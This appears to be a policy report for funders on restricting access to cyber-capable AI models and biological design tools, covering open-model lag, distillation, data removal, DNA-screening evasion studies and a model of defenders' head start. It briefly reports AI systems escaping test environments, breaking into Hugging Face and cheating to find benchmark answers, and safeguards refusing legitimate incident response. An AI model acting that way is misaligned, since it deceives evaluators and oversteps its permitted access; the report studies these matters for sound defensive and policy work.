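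To judge an access limit, a funder should count the time from when vetted defenders first got the restricted model to when an equally capable open model came out. This doesn't measure what defenders can get done in that time. The gap of four to five months for Mythos is a single case, and closed models have improved since. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, a day after Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, which started a new count for a stronger capability.

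### AISLE's claim that small open models were already enough

These figures all measure hacking as one ability, or at most a few. Within two days of the Mythos announcement, the security company AISLE argued that open models hardly lagged at all in finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, describes taking flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolating the relevant code, and asking cheap models, most of them open-weight, to look for security problems. Each model got the code, some context and a single question.

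One of the flaws was a 17-year-old error in the FreeBSD operating system that could give a stranger complete control of a machine. All eight models found it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Understanding the second flaw, a 27-year-old error in OpenBSD, requires careful reasoning about what happens when numbers get too large for the space that holds them. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, explained the whole problem. Qwen3 32B, another open model, described the FreeBSD flaw correctly but called the OpenBSD code robust.

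The most obvious objection is that AISLE had already done much of the work by isolating the code. An operating system has thousands of files, and a scanner has to find the few lines worth examining. AISLE acknowledged this and wrote that its tests did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves. It also asked the models how they would fit a long attack into the small space that the FreeBSD flaw offers. None came up with Mythos Preview's solution, but several suggested others, which AISLE did not test.

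False alarms were the other problem. After the post came out, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in every run on the old code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b got every run right.

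Even a much lower rate of false alarms would be a serious problem in a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a flaw, and a model finds all ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. The model would produce about 510 reports, and about one in fifty would identify a real flaw.

Fort's *System Over Model* describes how AISLE answered the first objection by scanning whole codebases. AISLE's scanner, nano-analyzer, reads each file separately. A cheap model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws, then reviews its own findings several times. AISLE ran the scanner for ten hours on about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of findings survived the review, and staff checked the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with the help of AI coding assistants.

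Some of the findings were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug and began adding a fix. Another finding was a memory error about 26 years old, which FreeBSD's security team was still investigating when AISLE published. It may be exploitable only in some configurations. The scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the related tests cost less than $100 in model fees, not counting the time people spent checking.

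This is good evidence that a cheap model can find new flaws without anyone showing it where to look, but weaker evidence about open models, because the scan used GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model from OpenAI. AISLE did give the file with the 26-year-old error to three open models, and each found the error in at least two-thirds of its runs. The scanner reliably found only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's main system had discovered earlier, and nobody knows how many of its hundreds of unchecked findings are real.

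AISLE also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It argues that the system matters more than the model, and it builds a system that competes with Anthropic's and can run on many developers' models. But it published its transcripts and scanner, so others can check the work.

If AISLE is right, withholding a model like Mythos did little to stop attackers from finding flaws, since cheaper models could already find many of them, but it did more to stop them from building difficult exploits. Kimi K3 fits this view, since it failed to complete a single browser exploit in July. GLM-5.3 suggests that the protection against difficult exploits did not last much longer.

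### Theft and imitation

A rival can also catch up by stealing the weights or by training its own model on the closed model's answers (distillation).

Theft of the weights would end a head start at once, since the thief would have the whole model and could run it without any outside filters. Storing the file isn't hard, since even the weights of Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, and fit on a single hard drive.

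Developers also have to protect their weights from their own AI agents. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July. The models were looking for a test's answers during an evaluation, and OpenAI said it was also examining what they had done inside its own network. This case and the outsiders' use of Mythos in April show that developers' internal controls can fail, though neither shows that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights.

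There is more public evidence of imitation, although much of it consists of accusations. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had already publicly alleged a campaign involving roughly 24,000 accounts. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu gave up on extracting Fable's cyber skills and turned to less protected models. Zhipu later released GLM-5.3.

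The timing raises some doubt about how much Fable contributed to Kimi K3. The export order kept Fable 5 offline for about half the time between its release in June and Kimi K3's on July 16, so Moonshot would have had less than three weeks of public access. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. This is plausible because Fable blocks high-risk requests, so its answers would contain little exploit work to copy. But Kimi K3 would also be behind if Moonshot hadn't put much effort into hacking skills.

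Blocking imitation may not delay open models much. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with far more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The score on Moonshot's own hacking test rose from 33.3% to 81% in about three months. If that training explains most of the gain, a developer with enough computing power can close much of the gap with closed models without copying them.

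### Removing dangerous material before release

To hold the 81% figure down, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights, a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The figure would have been higher without that step.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily with further training. Moonshot traced this to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

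It then tested two versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version.

The removal doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but most of the improvement over Kimi K3 remained. The score would have risen by about 57 points without the removal, which took away less than 10 of them, or about a sixth. This isn't very surprising, because writing exploits draws on many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Removal may work better where the dangerous knowledge is more separate from ordinary skills, as some developers of biological models hope.

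Moonshot defended the release by saying that it did not want to publish weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also said that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If that is right, the release gave attackers little that they could not already download. The argument fails as a general rule, though, because each developer can point to the last open release while the cyber capability of open models keeps rising.

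Moonshot reported how well the two versions exploit flaws, but not how well they find and fix them, which a funder would also want to know. If removal hurts defensive work just as much, it makes the model less dangerous without favouring defenders. Because the weights are public, someone with security data and enough computing power could train the missing skills back in.

The Chinese government may also limit such releases. In October, it proposed export controls that would ban technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities automatically (InternetUA, *Щоб не озброїти хакерів*, 2026, citing Reuters). Since the strongest open models are Chinese, strict controls could lengthen the lag more than anything American developers do.

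### The case for open defensive models

The Hugging Face break-in also shows why some defenders want open models. The company's security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

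The responders faced refusals during a real emergency. Fortune (2026) noted that the refusals received more attention than the attack itself. Hugging Face distributes open models and benefits when people value them, but its complaint matches what many other defenders have reported. The company added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to test it before an incident.

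Vetted access would have solved part of the problem, since a team that had already joined Anthropic's Defense Access tier should face fewer refusals. But a team that applied during an attack could wait two days for an answer, and the intruder at Hugging Face moved through several internal systems in one weekend.

Approval doesn't solve the privacy problem either. The stolen credentials in Hugging Face's logs never left its own systems. A hospital would have an even stronger reason to keep an investigation in-house, because its logs may contain patient records.

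Governments also worry about losing access, as the EU's cybersecurity agency did after the June export order. A downloaded model would have kept working. AISI points out that providers can't change or withdraw open weights that users have downloaded, and that users can adapt them to a particular task.

These advantages are harder to get than they sound. Few hospitals have the servers to run a model the size of Kimi K3, so they would need a smaller model or a supplier they trust. Open models also misbehave. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 violated its instructions in some of Irregular's tests, and Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes a warning that organisations may not know what is in such a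 model or whether it sends their data elsewhere. Running such a model on machines without internet access reduces both risks.

Some supporters of open models also think critics have exaggerated the danger. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in the autumn that an accidental open release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing harms without causing a new kind of disaster. His evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3 came out. After a run of critical vulnerabilities that people called "Black October", Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

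His comparison is limited because defenders had been using Mythos to find and fix flaws for more than four months by the time GLM-5.3 came out. The effects of GLM-5.3 therefore can't show what an open release in April would have done. A month was also too short a test. The attack on print-management software that reached 395 organisations began at the end of August and used an open-weight model.

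The case for open weights is strongest for tasks that existing open models already do well, such as reading logs and reviewing code. Attackers have those models too, so keeping a similar defensive tool closed would hurt hospitals and small security teams more than it would hinder attackers. The case is much weaker for a new open model that builds exploits better than anything attackers can already download. Funding its release would help attackers build exploits, the part of their work that closed weights had delayed most.

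## Access limits on biological design tools and screening data

Many of the biological tools that a funder might want to restrict are already free to download. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as genomes, to predict how a molecule or organism will behave or to propose a new design. Many of them work on proteins, which carry out most of the processes in living cells. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds. Their order determines the shape the chain folds into, which largely determines what the protein does. An average protein has about 300 amino acids, and there are 20^300 (roughly 10^390) possible proteins of that length, as the Microsoft scientist Bruce Wittmann explained on a Microsoft Research podcast. No laboratory could test more than a tiny fraction of them, so a model that suggests a few good candidates can save years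 of work.

Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, expects these tools to speed up the development of drugs and vaccines, but warns that people could also use them to develop new pathogens or get around existing treatments.

### Why so many of the tools are open

University groups build many of these tools, often for one narrow task, and most scientific journals and many funders expect them to publish their data and code. Few of these groups have the money or staff to check who uses their tools. Rules written for chatbots may also fail to cover biological tools. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* notes that these rules often apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and that nobody knows how well computing power predicts the danger of a biological tool.

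The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, assessed 57 leading AI biological tools in an index published in September 2025. They rated 13 Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning a closer look was needed, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Eight of the Red tools were fully open source. Only about 3% of the 375 tools in a broader survey had any safeguards.

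It is too late to restrict access to those eight tools. A funder can still influence who gets their successors, who gets the data needed to train them, and who can turn a design into a physical molecule. RAND is building an observatory to keep its ratings current, and plans to publish summaries but share the detailed assessments only with trusted governments.

### Redesigned proteins and the screening of DNA orders

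A protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. This usually starts with an order to a company that manufactures DNA, which carries the instructions for making the protein. Many of these companies use software to check each order for sequences resembling those of known toxins and pathogens. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) calls this screening a critical control point. Because the software looks for similar sequences, it can miss a protein that a design tool has given a similar shape but a very different sequence.

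In October 2023, Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, tested this weakness while preparing a case study for a workshop. They used openly available tools to redesign the toxin ricin in thousands of ways on a computer. Two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, then checked whether their screening would catch the variants. Up to 100% got through, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025).

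A White House biosecurity official called the finding the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity. The researchers handled it much as a security team would, telling a small group in confidence and working with screening companies on a fix before publishing. The major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two.

That fix might have worked only for ricin, so the team ran a larger test. It covered 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins that are under export controls or raise similar concerns and 10 came from viruses. The researchers generated 76,080 redesigned sequences and gave them to four developers of screening software. They also predicted the shape of each redesigned protein, because a variant that keeps the original shape is more likely to keep the original function.

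The software varied widely before the fix, with one tool flagging only about 23% of the variants. Ticong reported that average detection rose to 72% after most of the developers upgraded their products. The study is better known for a lower miss rate of about 3%, which AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) gives for potentially dangerous sequences. The two figures seem to differ because the 3% covers only the designs most likely to work. The 3% figure is more useful for judging the danger, since a redesigned toxin that doesn't work is harmless.

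In July 2024, the team gave the fix to DNA manufacturers worldwide through their industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The full study appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The first fix took about two weeks, but publication took two years, most of which the team spent deciding what it could safely say.

Nobody made any of the redesigned proteins, and Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* noted that it is unclear whether they would have worked. Later evidence suggests that many would not have. In a separate laboratory study with harmless proteins, researchers found signs that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to escape the updated software while keeping it working.

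Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then ran a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, giving the software only pieces of the redesigned sequences. They used 5,505 sequences of concern and 1,036 harmless ones, and scored each tool on catching the first group and passing the second. Two of the four tools did well without changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

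The team included employees of companies that make or use the software, so outside tests would be valuable. The team nevertheless concluded that the current software will stop being effective if design tools become able to make working proteins with little resemblance to natural ones. Screening would then have to predict what a sequence does, and no system that can do this is ready for use.

Screening is also voluntary, so it protects people only where companies use it, and some laboratories don't need to order DNA because they own benchtop machines that make it. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a guide for policymakers and funders, estimates that about 80% of commercial providers must screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully, assuming attackers can't tell which providers don't screen. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes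 free, automated software that also works on benchtop machines and keeps customers' orders private. This software could remove the cost that discourages some companies from screening, though it too will become less effective as protein design improves.

### Who can see the study's data

Publishing everything from the study would have helped other researchers build better screening, but it would also have helped people trying to evade screening. The experts the team consulted disagreed about how much to publish. When the team submitted a version without the most sensitive details, the reviewers for *Science* asked for some of those details.

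The solution was to give the restricted material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that decides who may have it. Anyone can read the paper. The restricted material falls into three tiers, and the team judged each to be more useful to an attacker than the one before:

- the redesigned sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the software caught
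- the code that produced them

Researchers apply by giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement tailored to the material they requested, which includes a duty of confidentiality. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, IBBIS may release material once the risk has fallen, and there is a procedure for passing it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the program permanently.

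Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that most people with a recognisable institution and a reason for asking should find it fairly easy to get access. Someone without an institution can explain why. Rejected applicants get a list of the reasons and can challenge them, which is more than some applicants to commercial cyber programs can expect.

To decide what to restrict, the team asked how much easier each item would make an attack for someone who could already download the design tools. An expert could rebuild much of the restricted material with public tools, so the limit mainly slows down people who lack that expertise. But it hardly hinders defenders, because the people who build screening software can get everything they need, and few others have any use for a list of disguised toxins. On the access criterion, the arrangement is therefore a good investment even if the protection is modest.

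### Managed access to the tools themselves

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, has proposed a similar approach for design tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts tools into four risk levels based on how much they could help someone misuse biology. A tool's level rises if its developer trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms.

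The framework also distinguishes between giving someone the full model and letting them use it through a hosted service. Hosted access needs lighter checks because the provider can still supervise it.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
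| 2, low | General model of many organisms, with no laboratory testing | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and tested against new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

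An "identifiable, legitimate" user has a working email address or phone number and belongs to an institution or group with a plausible interest in biological design tools. To establish a reason for access, the provider might also hold a video call or check a government ID, then look for publications, conference papers or an employer with a relevant mission. For a specific project, it would check grant documents or the institution's oversight, or ask a colleague who knows the user's plans.

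A vaccine researcher could therefore use a hosted level 3 tool with little more than a university email address, but would need to show a scientific record to download it. Many researchers would prefer the hosted version anyway, because they lack the computers or programming skills to run the model themselves. This is an advantage over most access limits, which tend to exclude small laboratories.

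Downloads are the weak point in these access limits. At levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello would have users sign a licence that forbids them to share the model, but Fortra's experience with pirated copies of Cobalt Strike suggests that a licence can do little after a leak. Carter and Butchello also mention technical systems that let a researcher work with the weights on a protected server without copying them, which looks like the better option for the highest-risk tools.

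The framework is still a proposal, based on interviews, six case studies and a workshop. Nobody has measured whether its checks would stop a malicious user. Yassif, who works on biosecurity at NTI, has said it will next define the risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access.

Other organisations have gone further in limiting access. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but offers the weights only to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. EvolutionaryScale offers its ESM3 model through a hosted service and has released a smaller version for academic research. Both safety and commercial interests influence these decisions. A rule that excludes drug companies but admits any university is mainly a way to protect a product, so a funder should ask what a developer's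 access tiers are meant to prevent.

The vaccine-funding coalition CEPI is planning managed access for an AI platform called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. It wants responsible users anywhere in the world to get the data and tools they need, and proposes to set clear, objective criteria for access in advance. It discussed how to do this at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 with the World Health Organization's Africa office.

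The usual signs of legitimacy favour researchers at rich, established institutions, and the people interviewed for NTI's framework worried about this. One wanted a person, rather than an automated check, to judge each application. Another pointed out that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear they could lose funding or face intimidation over their research interests.

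Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, would rely even more on institutions. Drawing on the rules that require banks to know their customers, they propose that institutions vouch for their scientists while providers monitor how the scientists use the tools. They argue that filtering a model's outputs is poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what an unfamiliar protein will do. Wittmann makes the same point about the Microsoft study. "There is no bad protein," he says, whereas a person can look at a generated picture and see that it is harmful.

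AI companies have also added filters for biological questions to their general chatbots, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. These filters may hinder legitimate researchers, as similar filters do in cybersecurity. Approval for Anthropic's cyber program doesn't relax the biological filters.

### Controlling the data and leaving it out

Restricting access to a tool achieves little if anyone can train a similar one. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological AI tools as a condensed form of their training data. If a developer publishes the code and the data, a competent group with enough computing power can rebuild the model without the weights.

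Biologists already restrict some data. GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Access to human genome data is usually more tightly restricted, to protect privacy. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares NTI's framework with a proposal in *Science* for Biosecurity Data Levels, which would extend tiered controls to biological data that could make AI models more dangerous. The two fit together well because NTI's framework covers finished tools and the *Science* proposal covers the data developers need to build them.

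A developer can also leave dangerous data out of training and then release the model openly. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested that excluding data on viruses and toxins might prevent a tool from producing dangerous designs. The developers of Evo, an open model that reads and writes DNA sequences, removed harmful viral data from its training set.

Users were able to restore the data missing from Evo through further training, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. Its successor, Evo 2, is also open, so its developers can't prevent people from trying the same. Removing data can't protect an open model for long if the data is easy to find elsewhere, even though biological knowledge had looked easier to remove than hacking skill.

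Excluding data from training should work better for a hosted model, because the provider can control any further training. It should also work better for data that only a few laboratories hold, such as new experimental results on dangerous pathogens. In both cases, the protection comes from limiting access to the model or the data. However, a model trained on little data about viruses is probably less useful to defenders designing vaccines against them.

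### How biology differs from software

In the *Science* study, the team fixed screening software through a process that closely resembled the disclosure of a software flaw. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes Horvitz imagining screening updates that arrive in the background like Windows updates, which is possible because screening is software. Protecting people from a new pathogen takes longer, because someone has to design a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and give it to patients. Even the fastest COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public. A funder should therefore demand tighter limits on a tool that could help someone design a pathogen than on one that finds flaws in a browser, because defenders would need much longer to recover from a mistake.

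Tight limits also hinder defenders less in biology than in software security. Almost every organisation that maintains software could use a tool that finds flaws in it, but most life scientists never need a model trained on the most dangerous pathogens. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at the two highest risk levels than at the two lowest, so careful review of each application for access is more realistic. But some of the people who need these tools work where new outbreaks begin, and an access program that admits only famous laboratories would exclude them.

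A provider that wants to vet these users can adapt the procedure DNA manufacturers already use, whereas the cyber programs largely had to invent their own. The manufacturers have recognised a duty to screen customers as well as sequences since at least 2010, and their consortium now has more than 40 members in 10 countries. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how they check the customer's identity, institution and stated purpose, which must be plausible. For the riskiest orders, they often want signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer, which is stricter than anything in NTI's framework.

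Attackers have rarely tested these checks. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. This is reassuring, as he intended, but it leaves a funder with little evidence of how well the checks would work against a determined attacker. Cyber programs face constant attacks, and their staff learn from the failures. A biological program may have to pay people to pose as suspicious customers to find out whether its vetting works.

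## Whether a head start for defenders shifts the balance against attackers

Vetting, patch-only releases and closed weights can all give defenders a head start, but it helps only if they use it to remove flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit. Software security has much more data on this than biology, so the evidence here comes from software.

### A model of the head start

Attackers reach parity when they get a tool as good as the one vetted defenders have been using. By then, defenders will have closed some of the flaws that attackers could find with it. The share closed depends on coverage, overlap and timely repair. Overlap is the chance that defenders found the same flaw an attacker would find. Timely repair is the fraction of those flaws for which users install a fix before parity.

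Share of flaws closed = coverage × overlap × timely repair

Suppose coverage is 60%, overlap is 50% and timely repair is 40%. These values are invented, but none seems especially pessimistic. Defenders would close 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%, of the flaws, leaving 88% open when attackers reach parity.

| Case | Coverage | Overlap | Timely repair | Flaws closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 60% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
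| Perfect coverage | 100% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Perfect overlap | 60% | 100% | 40% | 24% |
| Perfect timely repair | 60% | 50% | 100% | 30% |
| Timely repair halved | 60% | 50% | 20% | 6% |

The share of flaws closed can never exceed the smallest factor, which here is timely repair. Raising timely repair by ten percentage points would bring the share to 15%, while raising coverage by ten points would bring it only to 14%. If both improvements cost the same, a funder should pay for the repairs. Closing half of all flaws would require all three factors to be around 79%.

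A restricted program also helps attackers in two ways, and both reduce the total. The first is that patches reveal flaws. In the starting case, defenders find 30% of the flaws (0.6 × 0.5) and close 12%, so 18% are known but still open. Suppose half of those have a public patch that attackers can study, and that this early exposure does a third as much harm as leaving a flaw open for good. The exposure then reduces the total by 3 points.

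Leaks would also reduce the gain. The earlier estimate for a program with 50 members was a 22% chance of a leak within six months. If a leak gave attackers early use of 5% of the flaws, the expected loss would be about 1 percentage point, leaving a net gain of about 8%.

Slow repair reduces the gain and increases the harm from patches. If timely repair falls to 20%, defenders close 6% of the flaws, but harm from patches offsets 4 percentage points of that gain and leaks offset 1, leaving a net gain of 1 point. On these assumptions, the program would do more harm than good if timely repair fell below about 17%.

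Closing a given share of flaws can prevent a smaller share of attacks, because an intruder needs only one way in and can often switch to another flaw. But a program that removes the most dangerous flaws first will prevent a larger share of attacks than the share of flaws it closes.

### Whether defenders find the same flaws as attackers

Before AI tools, different people seem to have rarely found the same vulnerabilities. Ablon's 2017 RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, followed a stockpile of zero-days and measured the collision rate, the percentage that others independently discovered and disclosed in a given period. The rate was about 5.7% after a year and only 40% after 14 years, according to the trade publication CyberScoop.

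This is close to the measure the model requires, because it measures how many secretly held flaws others have also found. With an overlap of 5.7% and the other values unchanged, the head start would close only 1.4% of the flaws.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reported a higher figure, based on more than 2,600 vulnerabilities. Separate parties had found the same flaw in 12.7% of cases, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. For both products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. In the model, the 12.7% rate would give a result of 3%, and the Android rate about 5%. The difference from RAND may be partly due to the software, since many people look for flaws in popular products at the same time.

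AI tools seem to have raised the rate a lot. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote in spring 2026 that the kernel's security list was receiving 5 to 10 reports a day, compared with two or three a week about two years earlier. Most were correct. The list was also receiving reports of the same bug from two different people every day, which Tarreau said had never happened before (quoted in Willison, 2026).

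By May, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, was complaining about "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". Several researchers often find such bugs on the same day, according to new kernel documentation cited in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same still-secret flaws.

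The most useful figure comes from Samba, a widely used file-sharing program. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs had been reported more than once. An overlap of one third would raise the model's result to 8%.

Not everyone sees so many duplicates. In the same discussion, someone from the security vendor ROI AI wrote that they had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project and that nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026)). A dozen reports is a small sample, but the evidence from Samba also covers only one project.

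All of these people were reporting flaws to get them fixed, and nobody knows how often they find the same flaws as attackers. Two researchers who give the same public model the same code will probably get similar results, but an attacker may use another model, search other software or care only about flaws that are easy to exploit. So 50% is no longer an absurd guess for the overlap, but it is probably still too high.

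High overlap also has a drawback for a restricted program. CyberScoop reported that older models could spot many of the same bugs as Mythos. If attackers can already find a flaw with an older model, fixing it is more valuable, but defenders have a shorter head start on it or none at all.

The Linux kernel developers have acted on this reasoning. Their documentation now requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Public reporting is sensible if attackers can find the bug just as easily, but if only a restricted model can find it, defenders lose their head start because attackers can learn of the bug from the report.

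### How many fixes arrive in time

Timely repair depends on someone writing a fix and on users installing it. For open-source software, the shortage of fixes is already a severe limit. In November, only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers had a known patch, so the share repaired in time could not have been much above 12%, even if every user had installed those patches at once. Companies that fix their own code do far better at producing fixes, so installation is more likely to be the limit for them.

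The best data on patch installation come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. It covers flaws that attackers are known to have used, as listed in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Organisations have a stronger reason to patch these than almost any others. In 2025, more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws they had, down from 38% the year before. They partly fixed another 58% and left 16% unfixed. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, up from 32.

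A second dataset, with more than a billion records, looks more encouraging. After 28 days, organisations had closed 65% of the individual cases. The two sets of figures differ partly because they count different things. A hospital that patches 95 of its 100 affected computers has closed 95 of 100 cases, but it has not fully fixed the flaw.

On this evidence, a head start of four or five months, roughly what defenders got with Mythos, is long enough to install most fixes that come out early in that period. But in every year of the data, 60% to 70% of cases were still open after a week, so a fix published a week before parity would reach only 30% to 40% of the affected systems in time. About 9% of cases seem likely to stay open for the foreseeable future however early the fix comes out.

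The assumption that 40% of flaws are repaired in time is therefore plausible for a mixture of software. If someone writes fixes for 60% of the flaws in time and users install 65% of those fixes, 39% of the flaws are repaired. But the rate varies widely between programs. Bagnall describes engineers whose full-time job seems to be planning upgrades to OpenStack, which runs cloud servers, while small programs on their own workstations update automatically.

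Another problem is that organisations seem to have a fixed capacity for patching. The median organisation had 11 listed flaws to patch in 2024 and 16 in 2025. If it fully fixed the average share each year (38% in 2024 and 26% in 2025), it fixed about four both times. This estimate is rough because it applies an overall percentage to a median.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives similar evidence from the billion-record dataset, which Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied. In 2025, organisations patched 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of cases grew faster, so the share they patched early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

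If repair capacity is fixed, overlap and timely repair are not independent factors in the model. Suppose an organisation can install 40 fixes during the head start. If defenders find 100 relevant flaws, timely repair is 40%. If a better AI tool lets them find 200, overlap doubles from 50% to 100%, but timely repair falls to 20%, so the head start still closes 12% of the flaws. Finding more would then help only if the organisation got better at choosing which flaws to fix first.

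Verizon suggests that the data may show a limit on how fast organisations can patch. Abbasi, whose company sells security software and could benefit from this conclusion, argues that only automated patching can overcome that limit. The figures do suggest that adding staff and tools has had diminishing returns, but they don't measure the effect of automation. Organisations also delay some patches deliberately to test them, which makes sense after a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airports around the world in 2024.

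### Organisations that a head start may not reach

Coverage can look high because a few suppliers write code that nearly everyone uses. Murphy and Stone (2025) explain in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that this protects some customers less than it seems. A company that uses Apple devices or Google's cloud benefits from those firms' security work, but it often also has its own software and an unusual set-up that no supplier will fix.

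Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organisations" for companies that rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. Such companies are not rare. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year.

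A small company that neglected security could reasonably gamble that criminals would leave it alone, because skilled attackers are scarce and most attacks have needed a lot of human work. AI makes that gamble riskier by lowering the cost of an attack. If attacking a small manufacturer costs $10,000 and brings in $6,000 on average, a rational criminal won't do it. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same attack becomes profitable even though the company's security hasn't changed.

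Trailing-edge organisations therefore have the most to lose when attackers get the same tools, and are the least prepared for it. They tend to increase security spending sharply only after an attack, by which time the head start is over.

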